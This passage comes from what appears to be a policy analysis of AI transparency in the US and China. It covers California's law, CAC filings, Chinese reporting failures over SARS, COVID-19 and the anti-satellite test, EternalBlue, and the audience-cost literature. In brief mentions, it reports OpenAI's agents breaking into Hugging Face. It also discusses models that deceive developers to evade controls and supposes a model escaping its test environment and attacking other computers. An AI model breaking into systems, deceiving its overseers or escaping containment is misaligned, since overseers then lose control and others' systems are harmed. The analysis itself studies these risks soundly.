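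The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it met the deception rule.

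Unreleased models are harder for the public to learn about. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. California requires no public report until a company makes a model available to outsiders. Until then, a large developer only has to send the state, usually every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

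The computing threshold may already be too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's statement on 4 December that most of its recent models had used no more than 10^26 operations. Another user guessed that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. If the statement and the guess are both right, Anthropic would still need a published framework, but the laws would not require a report on its other models, however capable they were. California's technology department must consider each year whether to change the definition, and its first recommendations are due by January 2027.

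### What American companies choose to reveal

American companies also publish information that no law requires. In September, Anthropic released figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the figures, admitted that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

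In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's curve in response. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Anyone in Beijing can now study both curves, though no government negotiated their release.

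However, a company that volunteers information can also choose what to withhold. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, a high level of access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

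METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what is missing but have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. This is more disclosure than most companies allow, but much less than a suspicious foreign government would want.

### What Washington keeps to itself

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal officials a way to examine models before release while keeping the results private. Agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

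A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which can include critical infrastructure operators. The public might get the model much later, or never. Officials must protect the company's intellectual property and respect nondisclosure terms. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, so a company that refuses access breaks no rule.

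Rivals could exploit a published threshold, so there is a good reason to classify the benchmark. The reason for also keeping the voluntary framework for companies secret is less clear. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also reported the June pause in CAISI's published evaluations. The pause looked temporary at the time, but Congress began asking for an explanation in August. CAISI was still publishing no research in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report.

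The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

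Most of what the US discloses about frontier AI therefore comes from companies, state legislatures and the press. In 2025, a Chinese tester could have learned more from CAISI about how the US government tests models than in late 2026.

### What Chinese companies tell the state

Chinese companies have to go through the CAC before they offer the public a chatbot or similar service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. The process usually runs like this:

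1. The company tests its model against an official standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in its sample must be acceptable.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with other papers, including its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
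3. The provincial office checks the papers, tries out the model and passes the file to the national CAC.
4. If the national CAC approves, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.

A company that builds a service on someone else's approved model can usually follow a simpler local procedure. The Asia Society notes that the CAC also works with China's national computer emergency team and technical bodies linked to the industry and public security ministries.

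Under the 2023 measures, Chinese officials can later inspect a service and require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how it labelled the data, and how its algorithm works. No American agency has a comparable standing power over AI models. If a Chinese official at the talks wanted to know what data went into a popular Chinese chatbot, a colleague at the CAC could legally demand the answer from the company.

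Still, the CAC may know less about extreme dangers than these powers suggest. The filing was designed mainly to catch forbidden or harmful content. A model could handle all 31 risks well and still be very good at hacking into banks, and the required tests might never reveal it. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. California's law therefore requires companies to disclose more about models they use internally than the CAC's filing rules do, although Chinese security agencies could probably obtain the information.

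Chinese reporting deadlines can be very short. Under national rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to tell the provincial CAC about a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents. This comparison makes China's requirements look a little stronger than they are, because the Chinese rules concern damage to networks and data. If a model deceived its developers without damaging anything, the incident might not have to be reported.

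### What the Chinese public learns

Very little of this information reaches the public. The CAC's list had 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. It gives each service's name, company, province and filing number, but no test results, so readers can't tell whether a chatbot barely passed or which questions it failed.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the 2024 standard requires companies to disclose certain basic contextual information about their models to users. This helps customers decide whether a service suits them, but a foreign government can learn almost nothing from it about weapons or loss of control.

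China's most relevant public document on frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency response team issued it in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control, and adds a system for grading risks. The Asia Society calls it the closest China has to an official list of frontier risks. American negotiators can use it to see which dangers Chinese officials recognise. But it is guidance, and no company has to publish a report assessing its models against it.

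A change to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added the law's first article on AI. The article calls in very general terms for better risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It does not create anything like California's public report on each model.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined the safety pledges that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments on testing and transparency. But only half of the developers in Concordia AI's count have published any safety results.

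Some Chinese companies are unusually open about their engineering. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number and type of Nvidia chips it used and the hours they ran. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on a later model, R1, which included the cost of its reasoning training ($294,000) and some safety tests. American companies seldom reveal so much about how they train their best models. DeepSeek's disclosures also cast some doubt on the claim that fear of export controls stops Chinese companies from discussing their hardware, though DeepSeek had a strong incentive to publicize chips it could show it had bought legally.

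### Two scorecards

Two American-led projects compared companies from both countries in December 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, gave companies up to 100 points for disclosing specific facts about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded companies on 35 indicators covering both safety practices and disclosure.

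| Company | Transparency index | Safety index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The three leading American companies are ahead on both measures. But the five American companies in the table average only slightly higher on transparency than the two Chinese ones, about 33 compared with 29, and xAI scored lower than either Chinese company. Z.ai, which the transparency index did not cover, received a D on safety. IBM, which does not build frontier models, received the highest transparency score, 95.

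Both scorecards have biases. Chinese companies earn little credit for what they file with the CAC, because outsiders cannot read it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, acknowledged in its July 2025 edition that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. The transparency index gives points for facts that have little to do with catastrophe, such as how a company pays the people who label its data.

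The scores are now a year old and predate California's law. They support the modest conclusion that the best American companies disclose more about safety than the best Chinese ones, and that disclosure depends at least as much on the company as on its country.

### What a downloaded model cannot show

Chinese developers let anyone download many of their strongest models, and in this important respect they are more open than their American rivals. An American laboratory can run any test on these open-weight models, as often as it likes, without telling the developer. It can remove a model's safeguards and measure how much the model then helps with a cyberattack. Foreign testers cannot do this with the closed models of Anthropic or OpenAI, which run on the companies' own computers.

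The weights reveal much less about how the company developed the model. They do not contain a readable list of the training data or an account of how the company obtained it. They also do not show whether anyone tested the model for help with biological weapons before release, whether a manager ignored a bad result, or whether an earlier version escaped from a test environment.

Even a model's abilities can be hard to measure, because a tester may miss a skill that someone else later draws out with better tools or more training. A company's service in China may also have filters that the downloadable version lacks, so foreign tests of the download would not show how safe the service is.

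Inspecting a model's weights could not settle the distillation dispute either. If a Chinese model answers in the style of Claude, its developer may have trained it on answers collected directly from Claude, or on Claude's text that other people had posted online. Investigators would learn more from the developer's training records or from Anthropic's logs of who used Claude and what they asked.

Open release is also a business decision that a company can reverse. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025. If Chinese companies began holding back their best models, foreign governments would lose their easiest source of information just as the models became more worrying.

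### Laws against telling foreigners

Suppose a Chinese laboratory uses AI to find a serious flaw in widely used American software. A 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities allows the laboratory to tell the software's maker, but not to give the details to any other foreign organisation, including CAISI, before they are public. If the flaw were instead in the laboratory's own product, the laboratory would have to report it to the industry ministry within two days.

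The Chinese government has shown that it expects companies to report flaws to it. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a huge amount of software worldwide. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry. Joint work on repairing open-source software was one of the few topics that Kimmel's former officials thought promising. Chinese researchers could take part by writing to the people who maintain a program, but not by sending an American agency a list of unpatched flaws.

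Other Chinese laws are broader and vaguer. The State Secrets Law covers secrets in science and technology, among many other fields, and since May 2024 it has also required agencies to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive but not state secrets. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, bans illegally giving foreign organisations documents or data that bear on national security and interests, but does not closely define those interests. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires anyone to get approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, and officials can review exports of data they class as important.

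None of these laws lists safety tests as a secret. An ordinary test score for a released chatbot is probably safe to share, especially if the company has already published it. But officials decide what counts as sensitive, and an engineer who guesses wrong could go to prison, so a cautious engineer will ask for permission or keep quiet.

American law restricts sharing as well. Officials may not pass on classified information without authorization, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law allows it. Export controls can require a licence before a company shares unpublished technical information with a foreigner, even inside the United States, but they generally don't apply to published research. An American engineer can therefore usually make a safety method shareable by publishing it, if the employer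 agrees.

### Who is more open about what

The country that is more open depends on what the other side wants to know.

| Information | Where outsiders can learn more |
|---|---|
| A company's safety policies and test results | United States, thanks to system cards and state laws |
| The abilities of the strongest models on release | China, where developers offer more open weights |
| How companies train their models | Neither overall; DeepSeek has published more than most American rivals |
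| How the government tests models | China for content, since its standard is public; neither for cyberattack |
| Accidents inside companies | United States, mostly through companies and the press |
| The strongest unreleased models | Neither, apart from what companies volunteer and journalists discover |

Each government can also obtain information from its own companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has stronger powers over AI services offered to the public, while California requires companies to report regularly on risks from internal use of their models. Neither arrangement entitles a foreign government to that information.

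In November 2026, delegates from both countries needed special permission to share some facts lawfully. An American delegate could not otherwise reveal the NSA's threshold for a dangerous cyber model, or the results of a confidential test on an unreleased model. A similar Chinese threshold, if one existed, would almost certainly be a state secret. The 2023 measures also require Chinese officials to keep trade secrets they learn during inspections confidential.

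Leaders can lift some of these restrictions. Trump could declassify the NSA's threshold on his own authority, but could not as easily hand over a company's confidential test results. In China, Xi could approve the release of both kinds of information.

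## China's record of reporting accidents, outbreaks and weapons tests

Xi can release only information that has reached Beijing. If a Chinese company lost control of a dangerous model, someone would have to tell the central government before Beijing could use the incident channel. No known AI accident has tested this process, but it has been tested by other dangers that foreign governments needed to know about, including two epidemics that began in China, a missile test that scattered debris in orbit, and China's stocks of civil plutonium.

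Foreigners can end up uninformed in three ways. Local officials may hide bad news from the central government. The central government may know the facts but withhold them from foreigners. Or one part of the state may not tell another, so the officials who deal with foreigners do not know the facts themselves.

| Case | Local officials hid it from the centre | The centre kept it from foreigners | One part of the state did not tell another |
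|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | Yes, in Beijing city | Yes, for weeks | Yes, the army and the health ministry |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Yes, in Wuhan and Hubei | In part | Little evidence |
| Anti-satellite test, 2007 | No | Yes, for days | Probably, the army and the Foreign Ministry |
| Civil plutonium, from 2018 | No sign of it | Yes | No sign of it |

These four cases are a poor sample because they are all famous failures. Dangers that officials report promptly seldom become famous, and outsiders never hear about those that officials hide successfully. The cases can show how information gets lost in China, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more than in other countries. They also can't prove that party rule was the cause, because officials everywhere dislike reporting bad news.

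### SARS, 2002–03

The earliest known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China's southern Guangdong province in mid-November 2002. Yanzhong Huang, who studies Chinese health policy, traced the official response in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Local health workers noticed the strange disease by mid-December. Experts from the province and the national health ministry investigated in January, and the provincial health bureau received their report on January 27. It was marked "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of their staff had left for the Chinese New Year holiday.

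Under the secrecy rules of the time, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. Hong Kong soon had its own epidemic, and the disease spread from there to other countries. The ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak around 7 February, nearly two months after local health workers had noticed it. Guangdong's officials admitted to 305 cases on 11 February, after rumours had spread by text message. On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting the disease, and the government told the WHO little more until April.

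By early March SARS was spreading in Beijing, where the national legislature was about to hold its annual meeting. City officials hid the extent of the outbreak from both the party leadership and the public. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and kept their case numbers from the health ministry until mid-April. After a briefing from the ministry on 2 April, the cabinet declared that SARS was under effective control.

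The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the army's Number 301 hospital, knew this was false and wrote to two television stations, which did nothing. Time magazine published his account on 9 April. According to Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS*, Jiang knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals, while a vice minister was still reporting 22 for the whole city.

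On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials not to cover up cases. Three days later the party dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and the ministry raised the capital's case count from 37 to 339, according to PBS NewsHour's *Beijing Mayor Fired Over Handling of SARS* (2003). In Asia Society's *My Meeting With Jiang Yanyong*, the journalist who interviewed Jiang for Time credits him with making it possible for other doctors and officials to tell the truth.

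However, the leaders may have known part of the truth before Jiang spoke out. Fewsmith cites a press report that Premier Wen Jiabao complained on 7 April about the military's failure to report. If that is right, the central government waited almost two weeks to correct numbers it had reason to doubt.

By the end of May, the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials over SARS. They also rebuilt the disease reporting system. Until the end of 2003, figures from local health offices passed through every level of government before reaching the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. In early 2004 China launched an online system that let hospitals report each case directly. According to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, it cost 730 million yuan and ten years later covered 98 per cent of health facilities at county level and above. By law, doctors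 must report the most dangerous diseases within two hours and most others within a day, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*.

The government still controlled the press as tightly as before. On 12 May 2003 it issued rules requiring officials to report health emergencies truthfully, and on the same day a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could spend five years in prison. Two editors at Xinhua lost their jobs for publishing a document about the disease, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. Yu Guoming, a public opinion researcher in Beijing, said at the time that China's political culture more often punished officials for speaking than for keeping quiet (Los Angeles Times' *Media Hail China's War on SARS*). The new system gave doctors a faster way to inform the ministry, but no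 safe alternative if an official blocked their reports.

### COVID-19, 2019–20

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, told her hospital that three members of one family had an unexplained pneumonia. The hospital immediately told district health officials, and the national authorities knew by the end of the month. On 3 January, a week after Zhang's first warning, China shared information about the disease with the WHO and the United States, much faster than it had in 2003. Chinese scientists identified the virus in less than two weeks, whereas finding the cause of SARS had taken more than four months. Huang, in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, attributes this progress to China's investment after SARS.

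Local officials then made it much harder for hospitals to report cases. They excluded most suspected patients by setting strict conditions, including a link to the seafood market where several early patients worked. On 9 January, according to a Caixin report that Huang cites, provincial officials deleted two cases that a hospital had entered. Direct reporting stopped the next day and did not resume for two weeks. From 12 January, a new case needed confirmation from city and provincial experts and approval from the provincial health commission.

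Wuhan and Hubei province held their annual political meetings between 6 and 17 January 2020. Wuhan announced 41 cases of the new coronavirus as of 10 January and then reported no new ones for days. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in the city had developed symptoms by 12 January.

Requiring expert approval can have an innocent purpose. During a bird flu outbreak in 2013, the health authorities let doctors report unexplained pneumonia without it. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years, and laboratories could not keep up, according to *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*. The authorities then restored the requirement. The reporting system had a mixed record before COVID-19. It had helped detect several new bird flu viruses, but doctors used it too little.

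In January 2020, officials in Wuhan misled experts from Beijing about how COVID-19 was spreading. Medical workers in the city were catching the virus by early January, which was strong evidence that it spread between people. A team that Beijing sent on 8 January did not learn of these infections and found "no explicit evidence" of human-to-human transmission. On 19 January, a later team found that a single patient had infected 14 hospital workers. Its leader, Zhong Nanshan, announced the next day that the virus spread between people. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January, after five million people had left.

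Huang holds local officials largely responsible, noting that the party sacked its leaders in Wuhan and Hubei but no senior national official. This is weak evidence, because national leaders decided whom to sack. The central authorities also withheld information. Censors began deleting references to the outbreak on 31 December, and on 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories to move their virus samples to designated sites or destroy them. Huang infers, partly from leaks, that on 7 January Xi ordered measures against the disease but did not want them to spoil the new year holiday.

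Foreign scientists got the virus's genome from a laboratory in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen. His team found a coronavirus similar to the SARS virus in samples from Wuhan and told the central health authorities on 5 January. On 11 January, before the authorities released the genome, Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney published it on an open website for the team, in a post dated 10 January (Holmes, 2020, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*). Other Chinese researchers quickly released more sequences, and the data helped scientists develop tests for the virus.

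On 12 January the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", according to the South China Morning Post. They gave no reason and did not reply to the laboratory's four requests to reopen. The Hindu reported that it was unclear whether the closure was related to the genome. Even if it was not, other Chinese scientists could easily have taken the closure as a warning.

### The anti-satellite test of January 2007

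On 11 January 2007 the Chinese military used a missile to destroy one of China's own weather satellites, about 530 miles above the Earth. The test violated no treaty, but no country had destroyed a satellite since the 1980s. *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (Kan, 2007), a report for the US Congress, cites a US Air Force estimate that the debris raised the risk of collision for about 700 spacecraft.

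Washington raised the test with Beijing privately and received no substantive reply. The White House went public on 18 January. The next day a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman told Reuters that he had seen only the foreign reports, and a Defence Ministry official also denied knowing of a test. Australia's foreign minister said that China's ambassador in Canberra had given the same answer. Chinese diplomats confirmed the test to an American official on 20 or 21 January, and the Foreign Ministry confirmed it publicly on the 23rd, 12 days after the test. This chronology comes largely from Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors*.

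The diplomats may have been telling the truth. A Carnegie Endowment commentary in February 2007 argued that the military had probably kept the Foreign Ministry "entirely in the dark". Experts at an American military university drew a similar conclusion from the confused response (Saunders and Lutes, 2007, *China's ASAT Test*). They contrasted it with Beijing's carefully prepared messages about its first nuclear test in 1964. The Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* describes interviews in Beijing suggesting that the navy had not told the Foreign Ministry before sending a submarine through Japanese waters in 2004.

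Dean Cheng, an analyst of the Chinese military, disagreed in The Space Review's *The Chinese ASAT enigma*. He argued that the Chinese system works by consensus, so the agencies concerned had probably fought over the programme and agreed on it years earlier. A spokesman who claims ignorance may also be following orders. The ministry still probably did not know about this particular test, because it would otherwise have had time to write a better statement.

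Opinions also differed on how much President Hu Jintao knew. George W. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, questioned whether the civilian leaders had known. A Pentagon official, Richard Lawless, called that doubt "farfetched", since Hu chaired the commission that runs the military. Mulvenon thought it most plausible that Hu knew about the programme but not the date.

Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis talked to people involved in China's anti-satellite programme. *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens 2007) describes a project driven by engineers, whose superiors failed to foresee how other countries would react. Officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk to another satellite by about 1 per cent, which did not sound alarming to an engineer. Kulacki and Lewis could not determine China's intentions, but their account suggests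 that secrecy hurt China too, since a diplomat who knew about the test might have predicted the protests.

American officials had also kept quiet. The United States had monitored three earlier tests since 2004 and knew China was preparing this one, but decided not to warn Beijing against it. Chinese leaders may have expected Washington to stay silent about a successful test as well.

No quick reform followed. A month later, Mulvenon still saw no coordinated explanation from Beijing. Chinese foreign policy experts were already discussing a council to coordinate security decisions. The party created its National Security Commission six years later, but the commission helps only if the military informs it in advance.

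### Civil plutonium declarations

Power companies can reuse plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and governments can use it in bombs. In December 1997 China accepted guidelines under which it declared its civil plutonium stock each year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) contains China's declaration of 18 September 2017, which covers stocks at the end of 2016.

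China's next civilian plutonium declaration to the IAEA was still missing on 18 December 2019, according to an update to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018). In May 2021, Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* reported that the declarations had stopped.

Al Jazeera called the guidelines voluntary. The IAEA's English circular refers to China's "commitment" under them, and the Chinese version uses a word that normally means "obligation". But the guidelines are not a treaty, so China could stop reporting without breaking one.

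None of these sources gives an official Chinese explanation. Observers abroad suspect that China wants the plutonium for weapons, because the reactors it is building could produce a great deal of it. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, China decided in 1987 to end military reprocessing at one of its two plutonium plants, and the other had stopped production by 1989. If China now wanted many more warheads, its civil programme would be an obvious source of plutonium. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is the purpose, or whether the plutonium is for power stations and officials stopped reporting to avoid foreign scrutiny of the industry.

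The central government almost certainly chose to stop sending the declarations, or chose not to start again. Local concealment is an unlikely explanation because China's diplomatic mission in Vienna used to send them, and a clerical failure would hardly last for years. The timing also fits badly with the doctrine that a state hides while it is weak and can be open once it is strong, because China reported its stocks when its nuclear arsenal was small and stopped as the arsenal grew.

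A declaration was due every year, so other governments could at least see when one was missing. A year without messages on an incident channel does not show that a report is missing, since there may simply have been no serious accidents.

### EternalBlue, an American case

The US government has also hidden technical dangers from people who needed to know about them. The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows, built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and kept the flaw secret for about five years. Some of the agency's staff considered the tool so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, according to SC Magazine's summary of a Washington Post report.

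The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that its EternalBlue hacking tool exploited only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. A group called the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016 and offered dozens more for sale in January 2017. Microsoft released a fix in March, and the group published EternalBlue in April. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom, to more than 300,000 computers worldwide. The NSA's warning became public only that month, when anonymous officials spoke to The Washington Post, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

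Former NSA leaders defended keeping some flaws secret. Keith Alexander, a former director, said the agency reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it discovered. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, said that disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament" (Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*). Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) put more of the blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who had not installed Microsoft's patch. The Department of Homeland Security had urged companies to install it. But the agency never made clear to the public how dangerous the flaw was, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

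Since 2010 the US government has had a formal process for deciding which security flaws to disclose. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that every flaw went through it, and criticised the process because it could leave dangerous flaws unrepaired for years (Schneier, *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*).

EternalBlue is an example of a central government withholding what it knows. The NSA kept the flaw secret in order to use it, whereas the Beijing city officials who concealed SARS cases gained nothing from the virus itself. EternalBlue is closer to the likely problem with AI, because models such as Mythos can find flaws of this kind. If an American model found one, the government would again have to choose between using it and warning everyone, and the NSA would have a large say. The public learned of EternalBlue from thieves, so American press freedom did not help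 much.

### What would happen to a report from a Chinese AI laboratory

Suppose a model at a Chinese company escapes from its test environment and breaks into other computers. The company would normally report first to the CAC's provincial office, so the report would start at the local level, as the reports from Wuhan did. The company might fear losing permission to offer its services. Local officials might want to protect a valued employer and avoid blame, especially just before a political meeting. The four-hour deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents would not help much if they could argue that the event did not meet the definition.

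In one way, local concealment should be harder for AI accidents than for outbreaks, because China has only a few leading AI developers and the central government can watch them more closely than thousands of hospitals. But many doctors see the patients in an outbreak, and some patients travel abroad. Thailand found a COVID-19 case on 13 January 2020, while Wuhan was reporting no new ones. An AI accident confined to a company's own network might leave no evidence abroad and have only a few witnesses, all of them employees.

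A laboratory working for the army or the security services would be more like the anti-satellite programme. Saunders and Lutes report one expert's suggestion that the officials who approved that programme and the engineers who ran it worked in separate secret groups with little overlap. The Foreign Ministry was probably in neither. Whichever ministry staffs the incident channel might not know about an AI project with similar rules. An American who called to ask about a suspicious attack could be told, as Australia was in 2007, that the Chinese side was not aware of the incident, and could not tell whether that answer was honest.

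Even if the facts reached the leadership, it could decide to say nothing, as it apparently did about plutonium. It would have the strongest reason to stay silent if the accident revealed a military ability or a flaw that Chinese intelligence wanted to exploit. It might be more willing to report an escaped commercial model that was already attacking foreign computers, because other governments would soon notice the attacks.

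Jiang and Zhang Yongzhen's team made two of the most useful disclosures in these cases without waiting for the government to speak. The WHO could check Jiang's claim by visiting the hospitals, and scientists elsewhere could immediately use the genome that Zhang's team published. An AI engineer could also try to report an escaped model without waiting for the government, but would probably need to reveal company files to be believed, and could go to prison for it.

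## Whether central control makes a promise more reliable

If Trump and Xi promised pre-release testing, each side's trust in the other would depend on whether the other's leader had the power to make the promise, whether officials, companies and later leaders would carry it out, and whether outsiders would notice if they stopped. A leader with few rivals can make a promise more easily, but political scientists disagree about whether such a leader is more likely to keep it.

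### Audience costs

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) presents a mathematical model of a crisis between two states. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs grow as the public confrontation goes on. A bluffing leader therefore has reason to back down early, so the opponent can infer, without a war, that a leader who keeps escalating is probably serious.

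Fearon thought democratic leaders had an advantage in making threats because they cannot control how their voters punish them. Other scholars extended the argument to promises. A president who breaks an agreement may lose votes, a court case or the support of Congress, so foreigners have some reason to trust the president's word. A dictator who breaks an agreement seems to risk much less.

Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most authoritarian leaders also depend on people who can remove them, such as generals or members of a politburo. Soviet leaders ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the help of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

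According to Weeks, a leader faces audience costs under three conditions. People at home must be able to act together against him, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that he could lose his job. People hesitate to act together because joining a failed plot is dangerous. A leader who runs the security services can find the plotters, and one who chooses every senior official can surround himself with people who would lose power if he did. But elections and a free press are not essential, since insiders will know about a broken threat anyway.

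### What the studies found

Weeks tested this on 1,582 military disputes that began between 1946 and 1999. In each, one state threatened or used force, and she checked whether the target responded with military action. Targets that believed the threat should have resisted less often.

When she grouped all non-democracies together, democracies met less resistance. Earlier work, including Partell and Palmer's *Audience costs and interstate crises*, had also supported a democratic advantage. She then separated one-party states from "personalist" regimes, in which one person controls the security services and access to high office. The table gives her estimates after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

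| Government making the threat | Predicted chance of resistance |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| One-party state | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | about 44% |
| Personalist regime | about 48% |

Other states took threats from one-party governments as seriously as threats from democracies, but took threats from personalist rulers much less seriously. The results held when Weeks left out China, the Soviet Union and other countries with many disputes.

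These were threats, however, and a threat to fight differs from a promise to test software. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) studied cooperation directly, using a game-theory model and a database of events between countries. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than pairs made up of one of each. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the finding is discouraging for the talks, but it does not show which partner is less reliable.

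More recent research also gives reasons to be careful about simple comparisons. Tarlea and Weiler examined 1,567 documents from a round of world trade talks between 2000 and 2012, and argue that neither the type of government nor trade ties alone can explain cooperation. According to Stockholm University's research project *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)*, several democracies have recently reduced their support for international organisations while autocracies have taken on more commitments.

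Conconi and Perroni argue in *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?* that a government's ability to bind itself at home can make international cooperation harder to sustain. A likely reason is that such a government can manage better on its own if an agreement collapses, so it has less to lose by breaking one. In their model, this effect is more likely when one country's policies strongly affect others, as AI policies might. But they wrote about economic policy in general, and nobody has tested the idea on AI.

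Researchers still disagree about whether audience costs exist and how to measure them, according to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*. Such costs are especially doubtful for AI promises between rivals. Many members of Congress want a tougher policy towards China, so a president who dropped a testing promise to Beijing might gain support. Xi's colleagues would also be unlikely to punish him for breaking a promise that slowed Chinese companies down. Each leader might lose more support for seeming weak than for breaking his word.

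### Xi's position in the party

The difference between one-party and personalist rule is important for judging China, but Weeks's data end thirteen years before Xi became party leader. In 2018 China removed the two-term limit on its presidency. In 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, with a top leadership made up largely of his allies. He also chairs the commission that runs the armed forces.

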